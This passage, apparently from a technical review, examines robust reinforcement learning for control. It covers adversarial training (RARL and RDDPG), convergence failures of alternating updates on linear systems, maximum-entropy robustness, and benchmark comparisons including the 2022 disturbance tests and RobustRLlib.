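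"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares 50 policies per task trained with RARL against 50 trained with TRPO, the ordinary algorithm that RARL uses for its updates. On four robots that run, hop, walk or swim, the RARL policies had a higher average return, and their returns varied less, even without a disturbance. They also did better against new adversaries trained against the frozen policies, and when the robot's mass or the friction differed from training. The new adversaries pushed at the same points as the ones RARL had trained with, so that comparison favours RARL. The tests with changed mass and friction are better evidence that the robustness carries over to conditions not seen in training.

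When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the adversary learns pushes that make physical sense. If the cart is still and the pole is tilting, the adversary pushes the pole further over. If the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of motion. The cart then has to speed up even more to stay under the pole, and may run out of track.

### How alternating updates fail

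Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternating loop on linear machines, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. They used the priced form of the game. One of their machines has a single state variable:

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t).

The task penalty is x² + u² per step, and the adversary's penalty is γ² = 2.0736 per unit of disturbance energy, so γ = 1.44. The policy is u = kx and the adversary is w = −Lx, so each step multiplies the state by 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15L.

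Without a disturbance, the loop is stable for k between about 3.8 and 8.2. The frequency formula gives a gain below 1.44 only for k between about 4.95 and 6.66.

| k | Factor per step, no disturbance | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| 5.5 (solution of the game) | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| 6.6 | −0.27 | 1.37 |

When k starts at 4.6, the undisturbed state shrinks by 37% per step, but the gain exceeds γ, so the adversary's payoff has no upper limit. When Zhang and colleagues updated the adversary, L rose until the loop became unstable.

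Starting from k = 6.6 avoids this, since the gain is below γ, and the adversary settles at L = −2.56. However, when the policy then trains against this fixed adversary, the adversary's penalty counts as a credit to the policy, worth 2.0736 × 2.56² ≈ 13.6 times x² per step, while the policy's task penalty is (1 + k²)x². For k below about 3.55, the credit exceeds the task penalty, so the policy benefits from a large state. Its updates lower k until the state grows without limit. A force limit removes this incentive because it involves no credit, although a policy can still overfit to a fixed adversary.

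The remedy is a *double loop*, in which the policy takes one small step and the adversary then trains until it finds the worst disturbance for the new policy. If the first policy has a gain below γ and the steps are small enough, every later policy also has a gain below γ, and the policy converges to the solution of the game. After N policy updates, the average squared distance from the optimality condition falls at least as fast as 1/N. In simulation, simpler schedules, including updating the policy and the adversary at once, usually worked when the first policy had a gain below γ, but some failed.

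The double loop therefore needs a good starting policy. Zhang and colleagues find one by minimising the H-infinity norm directly. They raise and lower each entry of the policy's matrix slightly, estimate the norm each time, and move in the direction that reduces it. Starting from k = 4.6, the search reached a policy from which even single alternating updates converged. The search must still start from a policy that stabilises the undisturbed machine.

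### Keeping the gain below γ while learning

In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost grows without limit as a policy approaches instability, so any method that keeps lowering the cost in small enough steps keeps the policy away from instability. A limit on the gain does not provide this protection (see the earlier discussion of the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues).

The exponential cost from the previous section, which their theory covers, illustrates the problem. With the risk parameter θ at 0.2, the cost is finite only for loops with an H-infinity norm of at most √5. The 1, 1, −1 loop is exactly at that limit, yet its cost is only about 8.05. A search for a lower cost may therefore move directly toward the limit and cross it at the next step, where the cost can be infinite.

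If the policy crosses the edge, the game no longer has a finite value, so the next gradient is undefined. If the policy is learning on a real machine, the loop also loses its small-gain guarantee while the machine is running.

The 2019 paper compares three update rules. The *policy gradient* follows the slope of the cost. The *natural policy gradient* multiplies that slope by the inverse of a matrix describing how the state varies under the worst disturbance. The *Gauss–Newton* rule rescales the result again by the cost's curvature. The second and third are the two that keep the policy within the limit, provided the fixed step size is small enough. The proof reuses the old policy's storage function. After one step of either rule, this function also satisfies the dissipation inequality for the new policy, and a small adjustment makes the inequality strict, which certifies that the new policy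 is within the limit.

From any starting point in the permitted set, both rules reach the best policy in that set, even though the set is not convex and the cost may have other stationary points. The guaranteed rate is again 1/N. Near the solution, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step if noise reaches every part of the state, and the Gauss–Newton rule with the largest allowed step size roughly squares the error at each step.

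The paper leaves open whether the plain policy gradient stays inside the set. This is a drawback because the plain gradient is the only one of the three rules that a learner can estimate directly from trial runs without a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the natural gradient through the game instead. The guarantees also assume that the machine is linear, the policy observes the whole state and the gradients are exact.

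### Gain constraints and priced adversaries for neural networks

For neural networks, Minghao Han and colleagues made the gain an explicit constraint in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019). A second network serves as the storage function, and training penalises the policy when recorded steps violate a form of the dissipation inequality. The penalty's weight rises while the violation lasts.

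This constraint applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so it is weaker than a certificate. Suppose the inequality holds with a margin of 1 in 99% of states and fails by 50 in the rest. The average margin is still about 0.5, so the constraint is satisfied, but an adversary could target the 1% of states where the inequality fails.

Lee and Lee kept the penalty on disturbance energy and used neural networks for the other parts of the game. Their method, RDDPG, trains one network for the policy, one for the adversary, and critics that estimate the total cost of a command and a disturbance together. It updates the policy and the adversary at the same time, in opposite directions. It also adjusts the penalty through γ, the bound on the gain, raising γ when the estimated payoff of the game is positive, which means the current bound is too low, and lowering it when the payoff is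 negative.

They trained a small simulated drone to follow a path while the adversary applied forces in three directions. For comparison, they trained policies with four ordinary algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) in random winds of up to 5 m/s. They tested every policy in 500 episodes per condition, with random winds that changed every ten steps. The table gives the position error in metres for three of the methods, averaged over three paths.

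| Maximum wind | RDDPG | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 10 m/s | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 15 m/s | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 20 m/s | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

RDDPG was about 4 cm less accurate in light wind and about 14 cm more accurate than DDPG in the strongest wind. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary, because the other policies had trained only in the lightest of the four winds. Lee and Lee report that the ordinary algorithms failed to learn reasonable policies in severe wind, so a matched comparison may not have been possible with their set-up.

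They also report an "average H∞ norm" for each policy, which is the task cost divided by the disturbance energy, averaged over random winds. This does not measure the worst case, which could not fall when the wind limit rises, because winds of up to 10 m/s include all winds of up to 5 m/s. On the first path, RDDPG's figure fell from 247 to 74 when the limit rose from 5 to 10 m/s. The ratio can be large in light winds because part of the cost remains even in still air and is divided by a very small disturbance energy. At 20 m/s on that path, RDDPG's figure was 140 and DDPG's was 77, although RDDPG had the lower cost and the smaller position error.

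### Robustness from random actions

*Maximum-entropy* training, used in SAC, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's choice of actions and needs no adversary. Eysenbach and Levine proved that this bonus protects a policy against some worst-case changes.

The simplest case is a single decision among n actions with rewards r(a). The policy chooses action a with probability π(a), and its *entropy* is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Let an adversary replace the rewards with any r̃(a) that satisfies

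(1/n) Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ 1.

The adversary can lower the reward for one action only by raising the reward for another. The lowest average reward it can cause is

min Σ π(a) r̃(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) − ln n.

To prove this, let q(a) = exp(r(a) − r̃(a))/n. The values of q(a) sum to at most 1, and r̃(a) = r(a) − ln q(a) − ln n. The adversary therefore minimizes the average of −ln q(a) under π. The minimum is the entropy of π, reached when q equals π. Since ln n is constant, the policy with the highest reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward.

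Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8. A policy that always takes the first has a worst-case average reward of 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 55% of the time. Its average reward is 0.910 with the original rewards and 0.905 in the worst case.

The theorem is weaker for changes in the dynamics. Training on a modified reward that includes the logarithm of the original raises a lower bound on the worst-case return. But the set of permitted dynamics depends on the policy, so a designer can't set it to, say, all winds of up to 20 m/s. SAC's drone results illustrate this limit, since its position error more than doubled between the lightest and the strongest wind.

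### The 2022 disturbance tests

All these methods train against one kind of disturbance, but a real machine will encounter others. Glossop and colleagues tested whether the training also protects against those. They compared PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, a variant of RARL that draws its adversary from a group so that the policy cannot specialise against a single adversary. The main task was to balance a pole on a cart.

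They trained all four without further disturbances, then tested them with five shapes of disturbance: white noise, a lasting step, a short impulse, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave. Each shape was applied to the observations, the actions or the dynamics, in the last case as a force on the pole. They ran 25 test episodes for each condition. The score is the average over time of exp(−cost), which is 1 for perfect balance and close to 0 for any large error.

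The adversarially trained policies had no consistent advantage. RARL did slightly better than the others with steps applied to the pole and with weak sawtooth forces, which resemble its training forces. RAP did best with white noise on the actions. PPO did best with steps on the actions or observations and with impulses on the pole, and its score stayed almost ideal for steps of up to 5 N on the actions. All four failed quickly when the waves were applied to observations.

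The score is a poor measure of worst-case error. Errors of 10 m and 100 m both score practically zero. The score also divides each episode's total by that episode's length, so a policy that balances well and then fails early is penalized too little.

Glossop and colleagues next trained PPO and RAP with white noise. Policies trained without noise usually did best, even in noisy tests. Training with strong noise on the dynamics helped a little when the test noise was also strong, but training with noise on the observations reduced scores to almost zero. Training PPO for twice as long with noise on the dynamics did not help.

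Their supplementary tests give clearer effect sizes, measured by root-mean-square error. The next table gives results for RARL with a moderately strong adversary and for PPO with *domain randomisation*, which picks new pole and cart properties at random for each training episode. The figures in brackets are for plain PPO in the same comparison.

| Test | RARL | PPO with wide randomisation |
|---|---|---|
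| No disturbance | 2.98 (0.22) | 0.28 (0.18) |
| Random taps on the pole | 8.08 (20.1) | 1.51 (20.6) |
| Pole and cart properties × 1.5 | 5.79 (17.6) | 0.18 (17.3) |

RARL cut the error from taps by 60% but made the undisturbed error almost 14 times as large. Randomisation cut the error from taps by 93%, although the policy had never trained with taps, and raised the undisturbed error by about 54%. When RARL's adversary was only a fifth as strong, the resulting policy was worse than plain PPO both with and without taps.

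On a simulated drone that had to follow a circle, however, PPO with randomisation had a clear advantage only when the drone was unusually light. RARL and RAP beat plain PPO against the kind of disturbance each had trained on.

### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a far larger comparison. The library contains 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones for reference, and its tests cover 273 disturbance settings. Some of the algorithms learn *online*, by interacting with a simulator, while others learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings.

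The main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six ordinary ones on 220 settings, half for online methods and half for offline ones. The tasks include walking, reaching, navigating a maze and driving. Most settings change one physical property by a fixed factor. For the walking robots, the mildest of four levels multiplies gravity, body size or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4.

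Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and ran 20 episodes per setting. They rescaled the returns on each task so that 0 and 100 correspond to the returns of two reference policies. On the Hopper robot, for instance, 0 corresponds to a random policy's return of −20 and 100 to an expert's return of 3,234.

The robust methods scored higher on average than the others at every level of change. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, which on Hopper's scale would be about 335 and 166 units of return. Both groups' scores fell markedly as the changes grew.

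Many robust methods are built on a strong ordinary algorithm, so part of their lead over the average of all six ordinary algorithms comes from that base algorithm rather than from robustness. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods with their own base algorithms where they could. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all ordinary algorithms | Methods with a matched base |
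|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changes the training environment | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generates future trajectories | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 | 3 |

The difference is clearest for the last type, whose lead falls from 9.8 points to 2.5 when it is compared with the algorithm that all three methods build on. The interval around the 2.5-point lead includes zero. Offline methods may gain less because fixed recordings contain few examples of the altered conditions.

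Even a method's gains over its own base may come partly from longer training rather than its robust design. The first row includes two versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that distorts its observations. Both were trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, their base. Chen and colleagues followed the budgets in ATLA's original code, so the comparison is faithful to earlier work.

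All these scores are averages over episodes, training runs, settings and tasks. An average is only an upper bound on the worst-case return under the same conditions, which can be much lower. For example, a policy that loses 5 points in each of 20 settings has the same average as one that loses 100 points in a single setting and none in the others. A robust method could therefore have the 5.1-point lead at the most severe level and still do worse in the worst case.

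The settings are also fairly mild. Only eight of the 220 settings in the main comparison are adversarial, and those follow fixed rules such as opposing or rotating the policy's command. No setting uses an adversary trained against the frozen policy, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how these methods would perform against a search like the one that used 2,328 attackers.

#### Which disturbances each method resists

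A separate test on Hopper used 44 settings to examine disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and timing (delays) individually. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation, designed for changed dynamics, did best under both changed dynamics and delays. A version of ATLA with memory, designed for observation errors, did best on both observations and actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of disturbance.

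Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict its strengths. The online results support a milder reading, since both leading methods did best on their own target and were also surprisingly robust beyond it. The evidence comes from one robot, and the ranking may change with another. The test's gradient attack on observations works only on policies without memory, so it may have tested the leading version of ATLA less severely than the others.

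Combined disturbances were much harder. One test on Hopper combined altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes of 119 N, noisy motors and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. In another, a robot arm had to push an object while masses, damping, sensor noise and timing varied and the goal moved by 25 cm. The strongest online and offline methods from the earlier tests both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. The next largest drop for Hopper came from the delay, which alone reduced the score by about two thirds, while moving the goal reduced the arm's score by about a quarter.

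#### When a high score hides a failure

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to open a drawer and measured its joint cost, which is how hard it pressed against the limits of its joints. Under conditions outside their training range, SPiDR, which adds a penalty for uncertain safety costs, and PPO with domain randomisation both opened the drawer 99.6% of the time, but SPiDR stayed within the permitted joint cost in 84% of episodes and PPO in none. On a simulated humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

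The last test used a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. That blur altered the images by only 13%, while brightness changes about seven times as large barely lowered the score.
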